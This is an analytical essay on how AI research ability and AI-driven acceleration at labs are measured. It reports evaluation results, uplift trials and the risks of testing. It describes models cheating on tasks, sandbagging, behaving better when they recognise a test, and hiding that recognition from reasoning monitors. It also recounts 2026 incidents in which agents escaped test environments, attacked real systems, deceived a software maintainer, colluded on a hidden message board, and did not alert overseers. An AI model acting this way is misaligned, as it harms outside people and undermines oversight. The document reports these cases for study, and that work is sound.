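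When models saturate a test, researchers can still compare them by how much they help people. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants spent eight hours making a training script run faster with help from either Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, assigned at random. The participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This method can distinguish two models even when both would pass a simpler version of the task on their own, but a single task is a narrow basis for comparison, and the result doesn't measure how much a whole company would speed up.

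### What set tasks leave out

Before an AI sees a set task, someone has decided that the problem is worth solving, that one person can solve it in the time allowed, and what a good answer looks like. Making these decisions is much of a senior researcher's job. It is easy to test whether an AI can make a training script 20% faster, but much harder to test whether it would have noticed that the company should drop the project.

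In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists other differences that METR itself acknowledged. In METR's original tasks, the AI didn't have to work with or against anyone else, it seldom had to manage a limited resource, and few mistakes had serious consequences. Witkin goes too far in concluding that the results show almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. An AI that fails at tidy eight-hour tasks will hardly manage messy ones, so the tests can at least show that an AI isn't ready. They are much weaker evidence that an AI is ready. METR found that its agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole than when it was scored automatically.

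METR's November update included a few tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's staff scored. The staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are improving at designing evaluations. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. The bar may also be high, since many proposals by new human employees would probably not be useful either.

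Evidence from real work supports the same conclusion. OpenAI estimated that its agents' success on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. If we treat the two groups of tasks as taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours and apply METR's formula to the October figures, the 50% horizon is a little over two hours and the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes.

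Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such figures that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. Naam also arrived at 80% horizons of about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. According to Faisal, extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 to 41 times higher. Part of the gap may come from how people count the hours. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the company's code, a three-hour task there might take one of METR's contractors ten hours, which could explain a factor of about three. Most of the rest probably reflects unclear goals and work that is hard to check, which set tasks leave out.

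Epoch AI found a similar weakness in newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, including the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability. None met the standard Epoch sets for employees. Epoch mostly studies AI rather than building it, so this is only indirect evidence of how well the models would do the work of researchers at an AI company.

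### When a score misrepresents the model

A model can score below its real ability because the evaluators set it up badly. When METR changed its testing software, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon on the same tasks rose from 122 minutes to 164, while o3's fell from 94 minutes to 78. These changes were small compared with the uncertainty, and some were due to chance, but METR found that o3 and GPT-4o really did better with the old software. The effect can be much larger on other tests, as it was for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. An outside evaluator with a few weeks and a limited budget may therefore miss abilities that the company later finds, so a low score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

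Cheating can make scores overstate a model's ability. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) states that an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning caught many cases of cheating. METR's reviewers check suspicious runs and change the scores where necessary, but as models get better at the tasks, they may also get better at cheating without reviewers noticing.

The most worrying possibility is that a model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. In Apollo Research's *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 34% on arithmetic after reading a document indicating that a high score would lead its developers to remove some of its abilities. It scored 99% when it had a reason to do well. The researchers designed the situation to encourage sandbagging, so the result doesn't show how models usually behave in tests. But even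 a modest amount of sandbagging could badly mislead a resolver. If a model with the same curve as Opus 4.6 deliberately failed a third of the tasks it could do, its success rate would drop to 50% on tasks of just under two hours instead of twelve.

In 2025 METR judged that GPT-5 was unlikely to be sandbagging, based on an automated review of the model's reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a checklist about how it had trained and tested the model. By early 2026, METR reported that models typically recognize when they are being tested and behave better when they do. A model that recognizes a test can deliberately underperform on it while working normally elsewhere, though recognition alone doesn't change the score of a model that is trying to do well.

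METR has improved the automated monitors that look for cheating and sandbagging, but monitors that read a model's reasoning can catch only what the model writes down. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview during behavioral tests, it found signs that the model had silently recognized the test in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned this in only 1.1%.

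## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI development

Evaluators can also learn about AI's research ability by studying a company whose researchers already use it, rather than by setting it a task. They look at how fast the company's models are improving, how much of the work AI does and what the staff think of it. They then estimate how fast the models would have improved without AI. The projects are real, and the AI gets no freedom or computing power beyond what the company has already given it.

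The speedup is hard to estimate because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would progress if its staff wrote all their own code. Most of the evidence is inside AI companies, and the figures they publish measure several different things that are easy to confuse.

### From code to better models

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day to the company's software as they did in 2021–2024. Its staff had reported 12-fold productivity in October, while METR estimated that its models were improving about twice as fast as before. All three figures could be roughly right, because each step from code to better models can lose some of the gain.

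| Quantity | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | The code may be wordier, or nobody may have needed it |
| One worker's productivity | The worker may finish sooner, then wait for colleagues or computing power |
| Research output | The experiments may work without improving the next model much |
| Rate of capability gain | Benchmark scores may rise faster than performance at real work |

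Suppose a research project takes ten days, five of them spent coding, and AI makes coding 12 times as fast. The coding now takes less than half a day but the rest still takes five days, so the project takes about 5.4 days. In general, if AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor s, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If coding is half the work and AI makes it 12 times faster, the overall speed-up is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/12), or about 1.85. Instant coding would raise that only to 2. Speeding up a larger share of the work helps far more. A 12-fold speed-up on 80% of the work gives an overall speed-up of 3.75, and on 95% it gives 7.7.

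A company's research also depends on computing power for experiments. Thomas Kwa, one of the METR researchers who proposed the time horizon, cites a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

research speed-up = (labor speed-up)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

If computing power stays the same, a labor speed-up of 1.85 becomes a research speed-up of about 1.4. Researchers could therefore truthfully report that AI makes them 12 times as fast at half their job while the company's research speeds up by only 40%. Model improvement might speed up by even less, since researchers tend to use up the easiest ideas first.

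### How well workers judge their own speed

Workers can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them. For a trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), according to a later METR update (2026). The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. Kwa attributes part of this mistake to inexperience with AI, which is no longer a problem at Anthropic.

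METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial now needed 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones needed 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero.

The true benefit was probably larger, because the trial tended to lose the people and tasks that AI helped most. Some developers refused to do half their work without AI, and METR's pay cut from $150 an hour to $50 probably also discouraged participation. Between 30% and 50% of developers told METR they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

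This problem will get worse as AI improves and fewer people agree to work without it. METR avoided the problem in its pilot with the training script by giving everyone an AI, but that design measures only the gain from one model to the next.

Companies can survey their staff much more cheaply. In March 2026, the median respondent at Anthropic reported producing four times as much with AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this means Anthropic would be equally well off if it lost all its AI but every technical employee could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in one. The post calls this very unlikely. In May, METR (2026) criticized a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and concluded that the results were little evidence about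 the level of risk.

OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive (1/0.6). When OpenAI asked about computing power instead, the median answer was 30% of the team's supply, which implies a factor of about 1.3 by Greenblatt's formula. People may be reluctant to trade away colleagues, so the true figure could be higher. Still, this question is more useful than asking about productivity directly, because a trade makes people consider everything they would lose, whereas a question about productivity may just remind them of the last program that AI wrote for them in a minute.

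### What eight times as much code implies

Kwa tried to estimate productivity from the amount of code instead of asking people. The simplest version of the calculation treats research as a combination of code and everything else a researcher does:

research output = (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5

The exponents are 0.5 because Kwa assumes that coding took up half of researchers' time before AI. If each researcher produces eight times as much code and no more of anything else, their output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.83.

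This is higher than the 1.85 in the earlier example, although the code grew only eightfold. The earlier formula assumes that every project needs a fixed amount of code. If that were true, Anthropic's code could at most have doubled, because the other half of the work would have limited the pace. It grew eightfold, so either researchers are using code for things they would once have skipped, or much of it is padding. There is some evidence for the first explanation. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one researcher told METR people used to skip certain experiments because each idea took a day or two to program.

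Kwa also varied how easily code can substitute for other work, and the estimate stayed between 2.75 and 2.91 across a plausible range. Assuming that AI helps less with important code lowered it to between 2.33 and 2.66. Developers in METR's 2025 trial wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, and correcting for this padding has a larger effect, reducing the estimate to about 2. But AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when the volume was only 2.5 times the baseline, so padding probably explains little of the later rise to eight times.

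Kwa settled on an estimate of about 2.5 for how many times more productive coding agents alone make each researcher, though others at METR disagree. By Greenblatt's formula, this would speed up Anthropic's research about 1.7 times, and doubling the speed would require each researcher to be about 3.5 times as productive. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post written shortly before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, gave a lower estimate of 1.6 for the speed-up of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic.

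### METR's assessment of Anthropic

These calculations depend on guesses about how researchers spend their time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) instead started from the rate at which the models improve, the last quantity in the chain. METR published it on November 5, after working with Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29.

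Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's work on the estimate took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR examined Anthropic's benchmark scores for unreleased models and its records of training, computing power, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

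The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. If the scores had risen by 10 points a year before that date and 19 a year afterwards, for instance, the acceleration factor would be 1.9. METR dated each unreleased model from the day most employees could use it.

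| Analysis | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate, including the newest unreleased models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Earlier estimate in Anthropic's report on Claude Haiku 5.5, without those models | 1.7 |
| Other assumptions in METR's analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

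The main estimate implies that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it had previously made in about two. But the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from changing assumptions, such as how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, and Brinsa reported that METR found most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The bottom of that range implies hardly any acceleration. METR's overall judgment also draws on evidence it couldn't publish, and its team wasn't unanimous.

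METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

If 80% of a doubling came from AI, then AI alone raised the rate to about 1.8 times its earlier level. By Greenblatt's formula, each researcher would have to be about 2.9 times as productive to produce that increase, which is close to Kwa's 2.83. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because Kwa used figures from several months earlier and both calculations depend on rough assumptions. If researchers really were 12 times as productive in everything they do, research would be nearly 4 times as fast by the same formula.

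METR gave the 12-fold figure little weight for several reasons. It came from informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, where staff voted with emoji and probably didn't think for long. The Indian Express noted that it was also double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Even accurate answers would describe people's own work rather than the pace of the whole company.

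METR found that AI couldn't yet, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though staff described early signs that it soon might. METR saw no clear shortage of ideas, data or computing power that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It wasn't confident about this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

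### What Anthropic kept back

According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means recursive self-improvement), METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The cuts included key intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods were improving, and details of the bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could disclose that a conclusion depended on missing evidence, but readers have to take its word for what that evidence showed. Anyone resolving a forecasting question would have the same problem.

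Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a reply reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too. This concern is reasonable if faster progress is the danger, but it is a better reason to withhold the methods that caused the speed-up than to withhold every measurement of its size. However, METR acknowledged that some of the redactions were hard even to describe without revealing sensitive information.

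METR took no payment for the work, but Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analyzing data. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic before or during the project and declined it. METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. METR also noted that it could lose access in the future if it criticized redactions.

### The August risk report and the threshold

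The difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts shows why outside access matters. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster but hadn't yet doubled its speed. In the private version, according to Brinsa, the central estimate was a speedup of just below 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2x. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a speedup of 1.97x.

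METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low. But METR thought these models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. "Not yet a factor of 2" can be true of 1.97, but a reader would probably imagine a much lower number.

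On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock offering that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. As its policy allows, it based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

The announcement would settle whether Anthropic would declare that it had met the threshold, but not whether AI had already doubled the company's rate of progress. METR's best guess was that the overall rate had about doubled, but it attributed somewhat less than a doubling to AI. The uncertainty is large enough for Anthropic and METR to describe the same data differently.

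### Other explanations for the acceleration

Anthropic may have tuned its models to the benchmarks, which would raise their scores more than their ability at other work. But constant tuning would have raised scores both before and after October 2025, so tuning could explain the acceleration only if Anthropic did much more of it in the later period. METR suggested that Anthropic may tune its models less than other developers do. It gave this as one possible reason why including other developers' models lowered the factor to 1.4. The other was that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models understated how good they were.

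Naam gives a better reason to doubt that the benchmark gains carry over to ordinary research. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly than expected from extrapolating METR's chart. This suggests that a doubling on well-specified tasks could come with a smaller improvement elsewhere, though it doesn't refute the estimate for Anthropic, whose agents Naam's comparison doesn't cover.

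The acceleration factor also depends on which rate of progress is treated as normal. If Anthropic normally gained 12 points a year but the baseline came from an unusually slow period of 10 points a year, a later rate of 19 would give a factor of 1.9 instead of about 1.6. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported METR's concern that the company's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

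Progress across the industry was already faster than before during most of METR's baseline period, which ran from March 2024 to October 2025. Epoch AI found that the best score across all developers on the original index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. If Anthropic had followed the same pattern, its recent rate would be about 3.6 times its rate before April 2024 (1.9 × 1.9). A forecaster who asks whether progress has "doubled" therefore has to specify which earlier period is the baseline.

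The 2024 acceleration also shows that progress can speed up without AI doing much of the research. It roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-time jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Another new method could have helped Anthropic in late 2025. But the longer the fast pace lasts, the less likely it is that a single jump explains it, and Anthropic's newest unreleased models were still on the steeper trend.

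One company can also speed up while the rest of the industry doesn't, perhaps because it is catching up or has hired better people. Industry totals can speed up even if no company does. In spring 2026, Todd pointed out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Anthropic's rising share of the total was enough to raise the combined growth rate, even if neither company grew any faster than before. Similarly, the record for the best AI could start rising faster just because a company that was always improving quickly had taken the lead.

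OpenAI's data make it less likely that only Anthropic has accelerated. OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on November 22. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, before a company teaches the model to follow instructions or solve problems. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 through 2025. Based on the usual relationship between loss and the size of training runs, people would have expected a slowdown.

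This is useful evidence because it comes from a second company and doesn't depend on a pass mark or a choice of exam questions. But nobody knows how to convert the slope of the loss into usefulness, so a sevenfold change in the slope doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are becoming useful seven times as fast. A company might also lower this loss by training on more code that resembles its own. The data also don't show how much of the improvement came from AI rather than from more computing power or a person's good idea.

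### What companies could track

A single audit can't show whether AI's share of research is rising from month to month. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics that companies, governments and outside researchers could track over time. Some measure how much of the research AI does or how fast AI improves. Others measure the "oversight gap", the difference between how much human oversight the research needs and how much it gets.

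| Metric | What it could show | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' use of time | Which parts of the job people still do, and how long they spend checking AI's work | Relies on people keeping accurate records |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI has moved from writing code to choosing what to build | Someone has to define "high-stakes" |
| Number of researchers | Whether the company needs fewer people | A growing company may keep hiring even if AI does most of the work |
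| Capital share of research spending | Whether money is moving from salaries to computing | Also rises when chips become more expensive |
| Distribution of computing power | How much goes to different kinds of research | Commercially sensitive |
| AI permission lists | What AI systems have permission to do | Staff may not use every permission |
| Subversion incidents | How often AI works against the people overseeing it | Misses incidents that nobody notices |

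Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together, since none tracks automation perfectly. For example, if AI began making more high-stakes decisions while people found more defects in its work, the two together would be more worrying than either alone. They suggest that companies report sensitive figures to governments in confidence, perhaps as industry-wide totals, while outside groups estimate headcount and computing power from public sources.

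OpenAI already publishes some measures of this kind. Its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, 62% more than in September. Like the agents' running time, this doesn't show whether the work was useful. OpenAI also reported that documented work on safety and alignment, measured in weeks of staff time, grew by 77% between January and September. That helps answer another of Chan and colleagues' questions, whether safety research is keeping up with research that makes AI more capable. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between the two, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment before METR reached a conclusion.

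## Whether testing AI research ability is itself dangerous

Audits like METR's can show how much AI already helps a company, but not what the AI could do if people stopped directing it. A full test would measure this directly by having the AI do open-ended research with the freedom and resources of a researcher at a leading company, but running one may be too dangerous.

### The argument

In *AI Risk timelines*, a January post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Greg Colbourn (2026) called for a global pause on AGI development because forecasts gave about a 10% chance of AGI that year. The commenter fergusq replied that an AI could pass the tests behind those forecasts without being dangerous, and that a developer could train a model on just the tasks in those tests.

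Colbourn accepted that point, asked what better criteria would look like, and suggested AI research as good as that of the top staff at AGI companies. But Colbourn immediately added that we might then end up "crossing the point of no return in order to resolve the prediction market", and thought nobody should do that without first solving superalignment or control. fergusq agreed that it made most sense to forecast automated research directly, or through a good indicator of it, but didn't address the danger.

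Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. The ability that matters most for catastrophic risk is doing AI research as well as the best people at leading companies.
2. Nobody can settle whether an AI has this ability without letting it do such research.
3. An AI that succeeded would set off rapid self-improvement.
4. Rapid self-improvement would carry the world past the point of no return unless superalignment or control worked.
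5. Neither works well enough yet.
6. Therefore nobody should run the test yet.

Whether AI research ability matters most depends on the catastrophe. An AI could help someone start a pandemic without being able to improve itself. But for the risk of losing control to a self-improvement loop, AI research ability matters far more than any other, and the rest of the argument depends only on this claim.

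The question could be settled without a full test. The most convincing evidence that an AI can replace the best researchers would be that it had done so. If a company discovered this during its normal work, the question would resolve without anyone having run a test, at about the moment Colbourn fears. A ban on full tests would prevent any harm the tests cause, but it wouldn't make the answer arrive sooner.

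Whether success would set off rapid self-improvement depends on the scale of the trial. Suppose a company with 1,000 researchers has one AI do a researcher's job for three months. If the AI is as good as the best of them, the company has the equivalent of 1,001 researchers, which barely speeds up its research. Now suppose the trial uses 10,000 copies. The company has 11 times as much labor, so by Greenblatt's formula, with no extra computing power for experiments, its research runs about 3.7 times as fast (11^0.55). Three months at that speed produces about 11 months' worth of progress.

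The formula is rough and untested for changes this large, but it suggests that a small trial would be much less dangerous than the company's later decision to make thousands of copies. However, the trial would make that decision very tempting, because the company would know the copies would work.

People also disagree about how likely a catastrophe would be. Marcus Abramovitch, who replied to Colbourn in the same discussion, didn't think the chance of doom given AGI was above 10%. Someone who agrees with Abramovitch can still accept Colbourn's conclusion, because even a 1% chance of an irreversible catastrophe would far outweigh what people would learn from settling a bet.

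### Where the danger could enter

A full test involves several steps that could do harm, and some of them would happen anyway.

| Step | How it could do harm | Would the danger exist without the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model | The AI gains the ability, and perhaps harmful goals, before anyone tests it | Yes |
| Drawing out the ability | Evaluators build better software around the model, train it further or switch off safeguards | Partly. Companies improve the software and training for their own use, but have less reason to switch off safeguards |
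| Granting computing power and access | The AI can run large experiments and change important systems | Partly. Research agents already have some access, but a full test would give them more |
| Making discoveries | The AI finds a better training method or builds a more capable model | Partly. Daily use can lead to the same discoveries, probably more slowly |
| Escape or harm during the test | The AI breaks into outside systems or deceives people | Partly. Agents can also do this during training or ordinary work |
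| Publishing the result | Rivals learn that the work is possible, and perhaps how to do it | Mostly no, though leaks and new products also inform rivals |

Training may be the most dangerous step, and the test doesn't cause the training. The test adds harm only to the extent that the AI acts differently during the trial than it would have that month anyway. That difference would be large if a company normally required human approval for every big experiment but dropped the requirement for the trial, and small if the company's agents were already running most experiments by themselves.

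The discoveries would be hard to undo. A company could delete a model that the AI had built, but its staff would remember the method, which might also be recorded in files that other agents read.

Publication is a particular problem for forecasting, because the outcome of a question is public by design. Even if a resolver kept the method secret, as Anthropic did with its redactions to METR's report, and published only "yes", every other company would learn that an AI able to replace its best researchers was worth trying to build.

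### What went wrong in tests in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, published one of the most detailed accounts of a test that went wrong. In July 2026, it was comparing two versions of a cybersecurity exercise in which an AI has to find protected data on a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), agents acted against real people and organizations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. It acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

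AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they hadn't escaped from the test environment. It had also switched off the companies' filters against misuse. It did both to measure the most that the models could do, and it hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means, but agents also misbehaved in some runs without that mistake. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found them and reused its accounts, so its run influenced others that AISI had meant to keep separate.

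During an evaluation, OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown flaw to escape a sealed environment, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board. They often recognized that hacking real companies was outside their assignment, but most continued. Of roughly 1,200 agents, only a handful considered alerting OpenAI's staff and none did, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

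Anthropic (2026) found four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems, all during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but someone had left the connection open by mistake. In the most worrying incident, Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic's checks before release hadn't detected misalignment this severe. One of the incidents took place in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August.

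In October Anthropic disclosed more cases, which it considered less severe. Claude models had exploited basic software flaws, submitted forms they shouldn't have and bypassed limits on access to some public data, as Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. One model sent a police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to remember seeing someone who matched the description. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal but restricted some kinds of internet access during testing.

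The rate of such behavior varies enormously with the model and the set-up. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs for AISI, or about one in five, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's first search of its own tests covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one in 23,500. The two rates aren't comparable, because many of the other runs may have had no working connection and the search missed some transcripts. But an estimate of the danger of AISI's exercise based on Anthropic's earlier record would have been too low by a factor of thousands.

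AISI's exercise and Anthropic's four incidents were all cybersecurity tests, so they are only indirect evidence about tests of AI research. Anthropic considers cybersecurity tests unusually likely to produce such behavior, because they reward persistence in getting around obstacles and evaluators run them many thousands of times. A research trial wouldn't ask the AI to attack anything, and the usual safeguards could stay on. But it might last for months, whereas the runs in Anthropic's four incidents took about 10 to 34 hours. The AI would also have permission to use the company's code and a lot of computing power, so it could do serious harm without breaking into anything.

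Evaluators also can't assume that a model will hold back if it understands the consequences. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's exercise as a simulation and found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Results were similar for other companies' models, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

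UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. Evaluators can come close to this standard in a cybersecurity exercise by running it offline. The standard is much harder to meet in a full test of AI research, because the AI needs freedom that a secure environment removes.

### Reasons to test anyway

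Companies already use their best models for research every day, so refusing to test them leaves the danger in place and unmeasured. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during AI development. Refusing to test also deprives governments of information. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests after the July incident and could resume most of its evaluation work only about two months later. In the meantime, the British government had less information about the most dangerous abilities.

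This is a good argument for measuring AI's research ability but a weaker one for a full test. If a company's agents already have as much freedom as a full test would give them, auditors can study their work without adding any danger. If they have less, a full test adds danger that daily use doesn't. An audit of daily work can't show what the agents would have done if people hadn't stepped in, and finding out would mean removing those people, which is what makes a full test dangerous.

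A second argument for testing is that bounded tests involve much less than the research that would be dangerous. An AI can make a small training script run faster without building a company's next model. The argument holds for tests like RE-Bench, and there is little reason to stop running them. But limiting the task doesn't limit what an agent does to complete it. In AISI's exercise, an agent asked to get one piece of data from a simulated network ended up deceiving a real software maintainer.

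Limits that are safe for one generation of models may fail for the next. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admitted it hadn't revisited that judgment quickly enough.

Safer tests can also be less informative. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, two newer models took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 had. Whenever they took one, they had first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic couldn't be confident that they would behave the same way on real systems. Success in a bounded test of AI research is similarly weak evidence that a model can do the whole job.

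The most reassuring argument is that a slow self-improvement loop would leave time to stop. If each round of improvement took a year, people could study every new model before letting it build the next one. But Colbourn expected a point of no return not long after AGI, even if self-improvement took a couple of years. Stopping would require someone to notice the danger in time and be willing to act on it.

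Testers have a mixed record of noticing when models act out of bounds. AISI stopped its tests within an hour of the alert, but the first out-of-bounds actions had happened three days earlier. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident. It also tested new monitors that look for dangerous behavior in a model's written reasoning. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model kept describing the environment as simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the same behavior.

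Companies have shown some willingness to stop. Anthropic paused its outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. It also paused its higher-risk training for several weeks, although most of that training had resumed by the end of August. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI also paused some model work over safety concerns. But these pauses followed break-ins, which are easy to recognize as failures. A self-improvement loop might be harder to recognize because it could look like several quarters of strong business results. A company that stopped alone would also fall behind its rivals, and Anthropic argues that slowing the whole field requires coordination between government and industry.

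### The dispute over gain-of-function research

Biologists have argued about a similar problem for fifteen years. The disputed kind of gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new abilities in order to learn how dangerous it could become in nature. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka made versions of bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Supporters argued that the work would help health agencies recognize dangerous strains early. Critics replied that a laboratory accident could start the pandemic the research was supposed to help prevent. The US government paused funding for some of these experiments in 2014, lifted the pause in 2017 under a new review process, and ordered another halt in 2025.

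Much of the dispute was about how likely an accident was. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the health security expert Thomas Inglesby estimated that a year of such work in one laboratory carried a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic. Fouchier's estimate for his own laboratory was millions of times lower. The two sides disagreed about how much to rely on accident rates at other laboratories and how much Fouchier's extra safeguards reduced the risk. Estimates of the risk from a full test of AI research would probably differ just as widely, and there would be no comparable accident record to base them on.

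The closest parallel in AI is an experiment that creates a dangerous system on purpose. In 2026, Anthropic trained a model on 80 faulty exercises that let it earn rewards by cheating. The model then tried to break out of its environment, attack outside systems and evade safety monitoring. A second AI simulated the results of all its actions, so the attacks never reached a real system. Anthropic learned, at little risk, that this kind of training can make a model willing to do harm. A full test of AI research couldn't rely on simulation in the same way, because a simulated experiment wouldn't show whether the AI's ideas really work.

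The parallel with Fouchier's ferret virus is weaker when evaluators test a model that already exists. The virus existed only because his team made it, whereas an AI company trains and uses its models whether or not anyone tests them. This makes the case for testing stronger in AI than in biology.

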